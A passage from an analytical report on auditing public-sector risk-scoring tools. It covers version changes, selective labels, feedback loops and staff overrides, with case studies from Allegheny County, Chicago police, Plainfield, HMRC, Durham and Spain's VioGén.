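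An agency can get an earlier warning in several ways, all imperfect. It can count reoffending within six months as well as within two years, though this could mislead it if people start reoffending sooner but not more often. Several small agencies can pool their results if they use the same version of the tool and their areas are changing in similar ways. Any agency can monitor its inputs from month to month, but this reveals only a change in P(X), not a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome.

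An agency also needs to check groups of cases separately, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the total, as those from OxRec's swapped formulas could have done. But if it divides 1,000 people into ten groups, each group has the small agency's problem. At the 5% significance level, about one comparison in 20 will also look alarming when nothing is wrong, so an agency that makes ten comparisons every quarter should expect about two false alarms a year.

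If the gap is real, the agency can retrain the tool or just recalibrate it, which changes the percentages but not the order of the scores. Rahman and Tabassum compared the two using 1.35 million loans issued between 2007 and 2018. A rule that recalibrated after moderate drift, and retrained only after severe drift, kept accuracy steadier than retraining every year. If retraining costs five times as much as recalibrating, as they assumed, the rule also cut the cost of retraining by about 73%, with a modest loss of AUC. Their data averaged over 100,000 loans a year. A probation office has far fewer cases, so if it followed the same rule it would often be reacting to noise.

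### Ten years between checks

A large caseload doesn't guarantee a prompt check of a tool's accuracy either. The Dutch police use Preselect Recidive to score every young person they question as a suspect. The University of Amsterdam developed and validated it in 2013. It uses data from police records, including age, sex, earlier police contacts and past offences. Prosecutors, police, child-protection officials and Halt, an organisation that runs an alternative to prosecution for minors, consider the score when deciding whether the young person needs a fuller assessment.

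The Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security describes the upkeep of Preselect Recidive in a letter to parliament, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2025). The ministry aims to have such tools revalidated about every five years. Revalidation began in 2019, roughly on time, but problems getting the data delayed the result until 2023. Researchers then found that the tool predicted slightly less well than before and that the model needed changing. The university worked out the changes in 2024, and the ministry promised a new version by the end of 2025. On that schedule, young suspects would still get scores from the 2013 model for two years after the ministry learned it was out of date.

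The letter was a reply to the news site Follow the Money, which in January 2025 had called the tool an unreliable algorithm that labels young people as future criminals. State Secretary Struycken answered that people make the decisions, using other information as well, and that the score only helps determine whether a fuller assessment is needed. The old version would stay in use meanwhile because it still predicted better than professionals could without it. An independent committee agreed, and warned that without the tool, officials might stick to their first impressions and treat similar cases differently.

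This is a fair argument for keeping a slightly worse tool over having none, but the ministry had other choices. The letter contains no figures, so "slightly less well" could mean either that the tool ranked people less accurately or that its percentages had become too high or too low. In the second case, the ministry could have recalibrated the old model while it waited for the new one. The claim about unaided professionals is also weaker than it sounds because, at least for the original version, the ministry drew it from international guidelines and not from a comparison with Dutch officials.

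The four-year delay came mostly from waiting for someone to supply the outcome data, not from the statistical work. A deployer that plans to check its tool in five years would be wise to arrange access to the outcomes before launch, when it can still refuse to go ahead without it.

The ministry was worried about discrimination, so it also asked the researchers to re-examine one input, the number of times police have registered people in the young person's household as suspects. This input raises a problem for monitoring too, because police register more suspects where they spend more time.

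### The fraud nobody looked for

The counts so far assume that the records show what happened, but in many agencies they show only what staff found in the cases they chose to examine. This is called the problem of selective labels. Suppose a welfare office has two groups of claimants with the same rate of fraud, but checks group A four times as often as group B. It picks people at random within each group, and every check finds any fraud that exists.

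| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Actual fraud | 500 (5%) | 500 (5%) |
| Claimants checked | 2,000 | 500 |
| Fraud recorded | 100 | 25 |
| Fraud missed | 400 | 475 |
| Recorded fraud as a share of the group | 1% | 0.25% |

The office has recorded four times as much fraud in group A as in group B, but only because it checked group A four times as often. A developer who treats everyone without recorded fraud as honest will build a tool that rates group A as four times as risky. The tool would then pass a calibration check, because it predicts 100 cases in group A and 25 in group B, and the records will match as long as the office keeps checking as many people in each group as before.

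In this example, the office could get the right answer by dividing the number of fraud cases it found by the number of people it checked, which gives 5% for both groups. This works only because the office chose people at random. Real investigators pick the claims that look suspicious. If they find fraud in 15% of those, they know very little about the rest.

The office can correct the estimate with a random sample. It draws 400 people from each group, whatever their scores, and checks all of them. It should find about 20 cases of fraud in each group. Each person in the sample represents 25 people in the group, so the estimate is 20 × 25 = 500 cases in each, which is correct. The office can also use the sample to estimate how much fraud there is among people with low scores, and it may notice a new type of fraud that the tool hasn't learned to flag.

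The estimate is rough, however. With 400 people, the margin of error is about 2.1 percentage points, so if the result is 5%, the true figure could be anywhere from about 3% to 7%. To reduce the margin to one point, the office would have to check about 1,825 people in each group.

If a check takes five hours, even the smaller sample of 800 would take 4,000 hours, enough to keep two investigators busy for a year. If the office's usual targeted checks find fraud 15% of the time, the same effort spent on those would catch 120 cases instead of 40. About 760 honest people would also be investigated without any particular reason to suspect them. An office can reduce this burden by using lighter checks, or spread it out by setting aside a small fixed share of each month's checks for random cases and letting the sample build up.

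Some agencies can randomise decisions only for low-scoring cases. A child-protection agency could investigate a random sample of the calls it would normally screen out, but it could hardly ignore a random sample of the most alarming ones. Similarly, judges can't release dangerous defendants just to collect data. These agencies can still check whether low scores were accurate, but to check high scores they need outcome data from other sources, such as the hospital records that Allegheny's researchers used.

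### When the records go back into the tool

Selective labels create a feedback loop if the agency uses its new records to decide where to look next. Suppose the welfare office has 2,500 checks to allocate next year and divides them in proportion to the fraud it recorded this year. The ratio is 100 to 25, so it assigns 2,000 checks to group A and 500 to group B, as before. This baseless difference between the groups can continue indefinitely, because each year's records seem to justify the next year's checks. If the office instead checks only the group with more recorded fraud, group B's fraud disappears from the records.

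*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) uses an urn of coloured balls to model feedback in policing mathematically. Suppose red balls stand for one neighbourhood and blue for another. Each day the police draw a ball, send a patrol to that neighbourhood and put the ball back. If the patrol discovers a crime, they add another ball of the same colour, which makes a return visit more likely.

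If the two neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the share of patrols each ends up with depends on the starting mix and on luck in the early draws. If one has a slightly higher rate, the outcome is worse, because nearly all the patrols eventually go there when a fair allocation would be close to even. With a small difference this could take a very long time, and a real police force would probably change its methods first. The model is still useful because it contains no prejudiced officers or coding errors, so the loop comes entirely from treating discovered crimes as if they were all the crimes.

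Ensign and colleagues propose counting a smaller share of the discoveries from places that get more patrols. Suppose 80 of every 100 patrols go to the red neighbourhood and 20 to the blue one, and each patrol has a 10% chance of discovering a crime. On average, the police would discover eight crimes in the red neighbourhood and two in the blue one. If they keep only 20% of the red discoveries and 80% of the blue ones, they count an average of 1.6 from each, so the extra patrols no longer bias the count. Including crimes that residents report also helps, because those reports don't depend on a patrol being there, but in the model this only weakens the feedback loop.

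### A count in Plainfield

A policing tool is also hard to test on real data because police act on its predictions. If the software predicts a burglary, a patrol goes there and no burglary happens, the prediction may have been wrong or the patrol may have scared the burglar off, so the tester needs predictions that the police did not act on.

The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, examined predictions from Geolitica, software that the police in Plainfield, New Jersey, had bought. Geolitica was called PredPol when Los Angeles gave it up in 2020. The journalists already had its predictions for 38 police departments, from an unsecured server, but only Plainfield gave them enough data on where its officers had gone. Officials there told them that the force had rarely, if ever, used the software to direct patrols. This was ideal for testing the software's accuracy, and it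 also meant that no feedback loop could form.

The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) tested predictions that Geolitica produced for Plainfield between 25 February and 18 December 2018. There were 23,760 of them, or 80 a day, and each named a type of crime, a police shift of just under 12 hours and a box about 500 feet square. The journalists excluded the 129 whose locations officers had happened to visit, which left 23,631. They counted a prediction as correct if someone reported a crime of that type inside the box during that shift, and they enlarged the boxes to 600 feet square to be generous.

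Fewer than 100 predictions (under 0.5%) were correct. Geolitica treated robbery and aggravated assault as one category, and 32 of its 5,722 predictions (0.6%) were correct. The rate for burglary was 0.1%.

These percentages make the software look somewhat worse than it was. Plainfield had only 336 reported crimes of the types that Geolitica predicted, or about one for every 70 predictions, so the success rate would have been just 1.4% even if every crime had matched exactly one prediction. Unreported crimes explain some of the misses, but not many. The Markup cites a 2019 federal finding that 41% of violent crime victims told the police. If unreported robberies and assaults matched predictions as often as reported ones did, the success rate for that category would rise from 0.6% to about 1.4%.

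A more useful measure is the share of crimes that Geolitica anticipated, which was 34 out of 336, or 10%. Whether that is good depends on the alternative. Crime clusters in a small number of streets, so a map of last year's crimes covering the same area might have done as well. The police chief of Elgin, Illinois, another former customer, wrote that many of her officers thought they could make similar predictions from experience. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) reports that when her department complained, Geolitica replied that its predictions might not work especially well in places with little crime. The predictions are also harder to test in those places because there are fewer crimes to check them against.

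The count can't show whether Geolitica had become less accurate, because nobody had measured its accuracy in Plainfield at the start. But the police there, who paid $20,500 for the first year, could have found out how accurate it was much sooner than a probation service could. Each prediction covered a single shift and the police had the crime reports, so they could have checked the predictions the next morning. The journalists published their count almost five years later.

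## What happens when a tool is changed after it has been evaluated?

When an agency retrains a tool to correct for drift, only a new test can show how much of the old evaluation still holds for the new version. Allegheny County has had at least three versions of its child-protection tool since 2016. Chicago's police had six versions of a list of people likely to shoot someone or be shot between 2012 and 2019. In both places, researchers published an evaluation of the first version after the agency had replaced it.

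### Six ways to make a new version

| What changes | Example | What needs testing again |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Allegheny switched to a different statistical method | Ranking and calibration |
| Inputs | Allegheny dropped its records of welfare benefits | Ranking and calibration |
| Outcome predicted | Allegheny stopped predicting repeat calls to its hotline | What a high score means, and whether it finds the right cases |
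| Threshold | Allegheny raised the top score for a "low-risk" call | How many cases change category, and the errors on each side |
| Rules of use | Chicago police began quoting scores in arrest reports | The effect on the people scored |
| Population | Chicago went from listing 426 people to scoring almost 400,000 | Ranking and calibration among the newcomers |

A deployer that has kept its old records can easily test a new formula by running it on them and comparing the results with what happened. Testing a new threshold takes little more than a recount. New rules for using the tool are much harder to evaluate, because old records can't show how staff will react to instructions they have never been given.

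When a tool is changed, a sensible rule is to repeat whichever tests the change could have affected, and to stop quoting the old results until that is done. Requiring a full impact study before every change would be a mistake, because agencies would put off repairs, and families or suspects would keep getting scores from a version known to be worse.

### Allegheny's versions

The first version of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in use from August 2016, contained two models. One predicted whether a court would remove the child from home within two years if the county investigated the call. The other predicted whether someone would call about the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. The score the screener saw could come from either model.

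Version 2 of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool replaced the earlier version at the end of November 2018 and predicted only removal from the home. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) give several reasons for dropping the re-referral model in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. Repeat calls can come from a custody dispute as well as from abuse, and Black children are most over-represented at the hotline-call stage. Screeners also thought that many calls with high re-referral scores weren't worth investigating. When the researchers compared the scores with hospital records of injuries, the re-referral model added nothing to the removal model.

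These are good reasons, but the change altered what the number on the screen meant. In an example from the same report, the older of two children scores 12 for removal and 15 for re-referral, and the younger scores 7 and 11. Version 1 showed the screener the highest of these scores, 15. Without the re-referral model, the highest score is 12, although nothing about the family has changed.

The inputs changed as well. The developers dropped public benefits records, such as food assistance, because the live data no longer matched the data used to build Version 1. They also dropped most of the mental-health inputs, whose categories had shifted while the tool was in use, and kept only whether each person on the call had ever received a behavioural health service, and how long ago. Version 2 added birth records and the allegation made in the call. The county had at first left the allegation out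 because it thought screeners could weigh it themselves, but staff asked for it, and the Allegheny County Department of Human Services agreed because including it increased staff's confidence in the score. The new statistical method, LASSO, discards inputs that contribute little, and kept 126 of the 451 available.

The rules for acting on a score have a separate history. The software defaults to an investigation for calls the county treats as high-risk and to no investigation for those it treats as low-risk. Supervisors can override both defaults.

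| Period | High-risk rule | Low-risk rule |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 to November 2018 | Removal score of 18 or more | None |
| November 2018 to October 2019 | Score of 18 or more, with a child under 16 | Score under 11, and all children 12 or older |
| From October 2019 | Score of 18 or more, with a child under 16 | Score of 12 or less, and all children 7 or older |

Suppose the two children in the example are 8 and 10 years old. Under Version 1 their 15 put them in the range the county called high, and it investigated 47% of the calls in that category. From late November 2018 the screener would have seen a 12, with no recommendation. From October 2019 the screener would have seen no number at all, only a label saying "low-risk" and a recommendation not to investigate. (This assumes that the removal scores stayed the same, though a new model with new inputs would probably have moved them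 a little.)

Even the written rules have uncertain cutoffs. Vaithianathan and colleagues define the high-risk rule as applying to a child of "16 years or younger", but the message they reproduce from the screener's display refers to children under 16. It isn't clear which rule the software applied to a household whose youngest child was 16. For the first low-risk rule, the county gives a score under 11, but Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2024), two of whom built the tool, give a score under 10 in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*.

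The published accuracy figures also need a version number and a date. The developers first reported an AUC of 0.77 to 0.78 for Version 1. They later realised that they had sometimes put one sibling in the data used to build the model and another in the data used to test it, which made the test too easy. The corrected figure was 0.70. Version 2 scored 0.76, which looks slightly worse than the original figure, although the tool had probably improved. Version 2 still fell short of the 0.80 that the county said it hoped for in Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018). According to the same document, researchers had already rebuilt the tool once since its launch, months before Version 2 existed, so "Version 1" may cover more than one model.

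### Which version did the evaluators study?

Researchers at Stanford University evaluated the effect of Version 1, using calls from December 2016 to May 2018. The county published their results in April 2019, more than four months after Version 2 had replaced Version 1. It also announced that Stanford would study Version 2.

The second evaluation covers calls from 27 October 2019 to 31 March 2021. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, Version 3 came into use in July 2019. If that is right, Version 2 was in use between the two study periods, and Stanford evaluated the first and third versions but not the second, which it was supposed to observe. The evaluation probably starts in late October because the county widened its low-risk rule that month and evaluators need a period when the rules don't change.

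The date of Version 3 is uncertain. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which audited the tool, received the weights in use in July 2021 and understood them to be an updated Version 2. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* calls this model "V2.1", the auditors' own label, and treats Version 3 as a later model. Rittenhouse and colleagues may be describing the same model as the ACLU under a different name. They also mention an update in January 2019, when the available data changed, which has no version number of its own.

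The county was open about these changes. It gave the auditors the tool's weights and has published far more about the tool than most agencies do about theirs. But a reader has to piece the history together from scattered papers. In August 2026 the county's main page of research on the tool, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), still named only Versions 1 and 2. In October 2026 the county's general page, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, described the tool as in use without naming a version, and listed only evaluations of Version 1. It also described the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm", although Versions 2 and 3 predict removal by a court.

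The versions matter because the two Stanford evaluations found different things. In the first, a larger share of investigated children needed further help, meaning that the county opened a case or someone called again within 60 days. In the second, investigated children were 8 percentage points (20%) less likely to have a case opened than before the tool existed. The tool probably didn't cause that fall, because case openings also dropped by 18% among the abuse reports that Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate, where the score plays no part. But an agency that quoted only the first result would give an outdated picture of what happens to families. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Phase 2), dated September 2023, gives the pandemic and the timing of the tool's updates as the two reasons the evaluators found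 the second study much harder than the first.

Rittenhouse and colleagues partly solved this problem by using Version 3 to score calls going back to January 2013, including calls from before the tool existed, so that they could compare families on a single scale. They found that the tool had narrowed the gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children by about 31%. Their data end in October 2019, so most of the screeners they studied saw scores from Versions 1 and 2. The result therefore reflects the effect of having some version of the tool and can't be credited to Version 3.

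### Chicago's list

Chicago's police began using their Strategic Subject List in 2012. The Illinois Institute of Technology built it, and the police received $3.8 million in federal grants to develop it and its successor. The first version counted how often a person had been arrested with someone who later became a homicide victim, or with an associate of that victim. The 426 people with the highest predicted risk went on the list. Headquarters sent it to district commanders, who decided for themselves what to do about the people on it.

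Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood evaluated the 2013 pilot for RAND in *Predictions put into practice* (2016). They compared people on the list with similar people who weren't on it, and checked whether the city's homicide trend had changed. People on the list were neither more nor less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Saunders and colleagues suggest that some officers may have used the list to find leads for unsolved shootings, although the programme was meant to prevent violence.

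The list also missed more than 99% of the city's homicide victims. According to slides published by the National Academies, it included only three of the 405 people killed in Chicago between March 2013 and March 2014. Three deaths among the 426 people listed is still nearly 50 times the citywide rate, so the model appears to have identified people in real danger, though three deaths are too few to be sure.

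RAND's study came out on 12 August 2016. The Chicago Police Department responded five days later with a news release, *CPD Welcomes the Opportunity to Comment on Recently Published RAND Review* (2016). It pointed out that RAND had studied only the first few months of a programme that had since grown, and that RAND had not tested the model's accuracy. The department was now using Version 5, which relied on people's own recent involvement in crime, such as being shot or arrested for a weapons offence, instead of on their associates. It described this version as "more than 3 times as accurate" as the first and RAND's findings as "no longer relevant". The release mentioned "repeated quantitative evaluations" but gave no data to support the comparison.

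The Chicago Office of Inspector General later examined Versions 5 and 6. Its *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) found that neither the police nor RAND had evaluated Versions 2 to 5. The repeated evaluations may have been the developers' own tests, but nobody independent had checked the version the police were defending.

The inspectors also found that the police did not update the scores between August 2016, the month of the news release, and 9 January 2019, when Version 6 was introduced. For almost two and a half years, people arrested for the first time got no score, and people who already had scores kept them even if they had stayed out of trouble.

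By then the police were using the tool for very different purposes. In July 2018, 399,412 people had scores, because everyone arrested for any reason in the four years before the calculation received one. People who had been shot but never arrested were not scored. Officers had been mentioning scores in arrest reports since March 2015. The police also used the scores in a gang strategy and possibly to choose repeat offenders for tougher prosecution. They shared the scores with the county sheriff, the mayor's office and prosecutors, although senior police staff told the inspectors that no outside agency had access.

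Training had not kept up with the changes to the tool. The only course material for commanders described Version 3 and included an input that Version 5 no longer used. One district commander guessed that about 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but the police had confirmed gang membership for 16.3%. In August 2019, seven months after Version 6 launched, two of the orders on how officers should use the scores still referred to the old list.

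That same month the police told the inspectors that they planned to end the programme. The federal grant ran out on 30 September, and the police had made no plan to continue without it and had never obtained the model from the institute. They shut the programme down on 1 November 2019.

### Was the police reply fair?

The police were right that a study of Version 1 can't show how accurate Version 5 is, particularly when the two versions use different inputs. They were also right that the study had not assessed the model's validity, as Saunders and colleagues stated plainly.

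But RAND's main finding was about how officers used the list, and a better formula doesn't change how they use it. If commanders have little guidance and some use the scores to find suspects, more accurate scores might help them find suspects faster. To dismiss this finding, the police needed evidence that officers had begun to use the list better. They described one improvement, a programme of home visits with social workers that had spread to every district, but offered no evidence that the visits prevented shootings. The inspectors later found that nobody was monitoring how officers used the scores.

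"Three times as accurate" is vague. If it meant that the list would include three times as many of the people who were killed, the number would rise from three to nine out of 405, or about 2%. Saunders and colleagues had warned about this problem in their study, giving the example of a model that identifies six future killers per 100,000 people instead of one, which is a 500% improvement but still of little practical use.

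The police could have tested the claim with records they already had, by running both versions on data up to the end of 2013, taking the 426 highest-ranked people from each, and counting how many were shot by the middle of 2015. The count should have left out arrests, because RAND had found that being on the list made an arrest more likely, so including them would have made the list look more accurate. Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues (2022) did something similar with a separate model in *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It*. They trained it on police records for almost 644,000 people in Chicago, tested it on data it had not learned from, and reported results for the 500 people at highest risk.

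Showing that the programme worked would have taken longer. The police would have had to compare people who got a visit with similar people who did not, and follow both groups' injuries and arrests for a year or more.

The news release shows how hard it is to judge a new version from a description. The police wrote that the model did not use "which gang he or she is a member of", but the inspectors list gang affiliation among the inputs to Version 5. Both can be true if the model used whether someone was in a gang but not which one, though few readers would have guessed that.

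The police had gone through five versions in four years, and RAND took about three years to publish a study of the first. At that pace, no independent evaluation would ever describe the version in use, and the police could always respond that the tool had changed. An agency that wants to rely on that response should at least publish its own comparison of the old and new versions on the day it switches. It should also treat favourable studies of the old version as out of date if it dismisses unfavourable ones for that reason.

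### A postcode in Durham and a missing check at HMRC

Durham Constabulary in England used the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) to help decide which suspects could join a rehabilitation programme instead of being prosecuted. Two of its 34 inputs came from the suspect's postcode. Critics objected that this could penalise people for living in poor or heavily policed areas. Marion Oswald and colleagues reported in *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (2018) that the force was refreshing the model with newer data and aimed to remove one of the postcode inputs.

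Removing one of the tool's two postcode inputs answered a reasonable complaint, but it didn't show whether the tool had become fairer. The retrained model could easily rely on the remaining postcode input instead, and the number of earlier arrests also depends partly on where someone lives. To find out, the police force would have had to score the same suspects with both models and check whether people from poorer areas moved to a lower category. The accuracy figures it had already published were for the model with both postcodes.

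An agency can also change a tool by dropping a step that isn't part of any model. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, used Home Office travel records to look for parents claiming child benefit after moving abroad. In a pilot, staff also checked employment records, which could show that a parent was still working in Britain. The National Audit Office's June 2026 report on the crackdown found that HMRC dropped this check when it expanded the scheme. HMRC then stopped payments to families who had never moved abroad, including some who had only been on holiday.

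The system compared two sets of records and flagged mismatches. This was data matching rather than risk scoring, since it didn't estimate anyone's probability of fraud. The lesson still holds, because HMRC tested one procedure and then used another. As an invented example, suppose a pilot flags 1,000 families, of whom 400 still live in Britain, and the employment check clears 300 of those 400. The agency then writes to 700 families and is wrong about 100 of them, or 14%. Without the check, it writes to all 1,000 and is wrong about 400, or 40%. The travel data and the matching rule are the same in both cases, so a monitor who watched only the matching would see no change.

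Staff in a pilot are often careful in ways that nobody thinks of as part of the design, and the pilot's results depend on that care. So the employment check may have looked like an unnecessary administrative step that slowed things down.

### Spain's numbered protocols

Spain has kept better track of the versions of VioGén, which its police have used since 2007 to assess the risk that a man who has abused his partner or former partner will attack her again. Officers fill in a questionnaire, and the system assigns a risk level that determines how much protection the police must offer. The questionnaires have version numbers. For example, version 5.0 of the main form came into use in 2019 and added a separate scale for the risk of homicide. Juan José López-Ossorio and colleagues have published several validations in academic journals, so outsiders can debate the results for a particular form.

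In January 2025 the Interior Ministry introduced a revised system, VioGén 2. Among other changes, it abolished the lowest level, "no risk appreciated", so every woman with an active case is now rated low risk or above. This answered a serious criticism, since men had killed women whom the system had placed at the lowest levels, but it also changed what "low" means. Suppose that 1% of the 5,000 women at the abolished level were attacked again, as were 5% of the 4,000 at low risk. Merging the two groups lowers the rate at the low level from 5% to 2.8%, which makes women at low risk appear safer even though nobody's risk has changed.

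Validations from before 2025 therefore don't cover the new levels. Their independence is also questionable, because some of the researchers worked for the ministry that runs the system. Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, made this lack of independent scrutiny a central criticism in 2022. Numbering the versions makes it possible to check a tool, but someone outside the ministry still has to check it.

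### What a change log needs

A change log is a dated list of every change to a tool. Each entry should record the new version's number and the exact date it went live, and the software should store that number with every score. Investigators who find a fault can then identify the affected cases. A change log would also have settled when Allegheny began using Version 3.

The entry should state the old and new rules precisely enough for a programmer to reproduce both, including what happens at the boundary, since "under 16" and "16 or younger" are different rules. It should cover staff's manual checks as well as the software, and steps the agency has removed as well as added, or changes like HMRC's will go unrecorded. It should also include changes made by other agencies, such as the new mental-health categories that altered Allegheny's inputs.

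The deployer then runs both versions on the same recent cases and records how many people move to a higher or lower category, with separate figures for the groups it is most worried about. If the outcomes are already known, it also reports AUC and calibration for each version. The comparison is only possible if the old version still runs, so the deployer has to archive the code as well as the documentation. Chicago's police never had the code for their own model and would have had to ask the institute.

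The entry should also give the reason for the change, the name of the official who approved it, and the date staff received new instructions. It should list the published evaluations and mark which of their results still apply. The AUC still applies after a change in the threshold, but the error rates do not, and very few results apply after a change in the outcome the tool predicts. The official who approves the change should have to complete this list before the new version goes live, while any problem it reveals can still delay the release.

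## Did caseworkers or the people scored catch the errors?

A change log helps only if someone suspects a fault and checks the log. The staff who use a score and the person it describes are best placed to notice that it is wrong. In Allegheny County, screeners often made sensible decisions despite wrong scores, but the fault behind those scores lasted more than two years. In Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands, agencies kept using the tools despite complaints and appeals.

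### Zeros in Allegheny County

When a screener entered a call, Allegheny's tool queried the county's databases for the family's history. Some of these live queries wrongly returned zero, so the model could treat a parent with five earlier reports as having none. The cause may have been a programming mistake described by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, in which the queries for some inputs searched the tables that hold a family's data later in a case, but at the time of the call the data was still in temporary tables.

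De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied what staff did with the wrong scores. The researchers recalculated each score from corrected inputs and compared it with the one the screener had seen. They excluded calls about which the screener had no choice, such as those the law required the county to investigate, which left 11,802 calls from the tool's first 17 months. In most of these calls, the displayed score matched the recalculated one or came very close.

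Calls that met Version 1's high-risk rule carried a "mandatory" label, which supervisors could overrule.

| Calls | Share the county investigated |
|---|---|
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, too low | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct or too high | About 30% |
| All calls labelled "mandatory" | 66% |
| Calls labelled "mandatory" by mistake | 57% |

The first two rows show that the county investigated about twice as many of the families whose scores were too low. The rows would be the same if staff had simply followed the score. Among calls that should have had the "mandatory" label, the investigation rate was about the same however low the displayed score was.

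These seem to have been good decisions. Of the families investigated after a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. The caseworkers who visited the families could not see the scores, so these can't have influenced them directly.

Staff were much worse at catching scores that were too high. Except at the top of the scale, a family with an inflated score was about as likely to be investigated as a family whose score was correctly that high. At the top, staff still investigated 57% of the families that the software had labelled by mistake.

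### Good decisions, undiscovered fault

De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that people can guard against wrong scores. Their results support this but don't show that screeners recognised the scores as wrong. A screener who never looked at the score would produce much the same pattern, because the family's records still contained the earlier reports that the model had missed. This explanation is plausible, since according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, only 39% of screeners said in early 2017 that they always or almost always used the tool to inform their recommendations.

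The screeners also had advantages that staff elsewhere may lack. They had details from the call, they could open the family's records, and many had learned the job before the tool existed.

The recalculated scores may also exaggerate the screeners' skill. They drew on later versions of the records, which might include what staff had learned since, such as which adult was the likely abuser. If an investigation added information that raised the recalculated score, the original would look too low, and the screener would seem to have spotted the error. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes mattered less than the zeros.

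According to *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022), the fault lasted until February 2019 and the screeners were not aware of it. But in the county's surveys during the first six months or so, nearly three-quarters of them said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11% said they often did. Some probably meant something other than this fault, such as the model's failure to reflect a family's recent progress. Screeners responded to these scores by telling a supervisor, contacting technical staff or checking the data themselves. A screener who checks the data and makes the right decision resolves one family's case but leaves no evidence of a wider problem.

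Screeners could not easily have diagnosed the fault, because they saw the score without the inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that displaying the inputs might have exposed the zeros. It might also have led screeners to trust the summary and stop opening the records.

### Does experience help?

Cheng and Chouldechova followed 76 screeners up to the end of 2019. Eleven were senior, meaning they had handled at least 300 calls before the tool was introduced and at least 300 after. Sixteen were junior, meaning they had never done the job without the tool, and the rest were temporary.

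The senior screeners relied slightly less on the score than the junior ones. For otherwise similar calls, each extra point on the 20-point scale raised the chance of an investigation by 0.8 percentage points with a senior screener and 1.1 with a junior one. But the researchers found no evidence that experience made staff better at compensating for wrong scores. That is mildly reassuring, since eventually every screener will have learned the job using scores.

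The follow-up also gives a better estimate of how much staff corrected for wrong scores. At the same displayed score, the county was 27 percentage points more likely to investigate if the score was too low than if it was correct. The gap shrank to 12 points after the researchers controlled for the type of allegation, the family's characteristics, the month and the supervisor, so factors that screeners would have considered anyway can explain more than half of the apparent correction. If the score was too high, the chance of an investigation fell by only about 4 points.

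The fault also distorted a check for racial bias. At the same displayed score, the county was 3.5 percentage points more likely to investigate a call about a Black child than one about a white child. Scores for white children were more often too high, and the gap almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for the errors. An auditor who trusted the displayed scores could have blamed the screeners for a gap that came largely from the software.

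### What 78% agreement can mean

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong. It can cause errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the computer raised no alarm, and errors of commission, in which a person acts on a false alarm. Earlier research reviewed by De-Arteaga and colleagues found that time pressure and complex tasks make automation bias more likely, and that having to answer for one's decisions makes it less likely. People show the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, when they stop using a tool after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is still more accurate than they are.

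Deference can also depend on whether an error is lenient or harsh. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study from Maryland, where human mistakes had produced some incorrect sentencing recommendations. For violent offences, judges were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient recommendations than mistakenly harsh ones, which they tended to discount. In an online experiment that Cheng and Chouldechova describe, people who saw a pretrial risk assessment made less accurate predictions than the tool alone and could not judge the tool's accuracy.

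Agencies often rely on a simpler measure, the rate at which staff agree with the tool. Dutch probation officers' final judgement matched OxRec's result in 78% of cases, and Eticas reported that Spanish police kept VioGén's automatic risk level in about 95%. Staff and a good tool should agree most of the time, so neither figure alone shows that staff were deferring to the tool.

Suppose two probation offices each compare the officer's risk category with the tool's for 100 people, and each finds 78 matches. In the first office, officers write down their own judgement before they see the tool's result and never change it. In the second, officers initially agree with the tool about 50 people, then change their minds to match it for another 28 after seeing its result. The number of matches therefore doesn't show how much the tool influenced the officers.

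Some matches also happen by chance. If an officer and a tool each rate 50% of people low, 30% medium and 20% high, with no connection between their ratings, they will still agree 38% of the time.

The Dutch service may be able to find out which kind of office it resembles. It can recalculate its old scores to identify the cases in which OxRec displayed the wrong category. Officers who judged independently should have agreed with OxRec less often in those cases than in the rest. If they agreed just as often, they were probably following the score. The service would have to compare people at a similar distance from a threshold, because officers are likely to disagree more about borderline cases anyway.

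### What an override log must record

Allegheny's supervisors had to document each time they overruled the "mandatory" label, and the county reviewed these overrides. Over the life of Version 1, the county investigated only 61% of the calls with that label. (The 66% that De-Arteaga and colleagues report covers a shorter period and leaves out some calls.) The Allegheny County Department of Human Services attributed this partly to the screeners. Many of the children were older, and the allegations did not seem to staff like abuse or neglect, although hospital data confirmed that such children had a higher risk of serious injury. The department considered pressing staff more strongly to follow the tool.

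That explanation is probably right for many of the calls, but the software also put the label on some of the wrong families. Those mistakes would have been hard to detect from the overall override rate. Suppose one label in ten was a mistake, and supervisors overruled 43% of the mistaken labels and 33% of the correct ones. The overall rate would be 34%, only one point higher than if every label had been correct.

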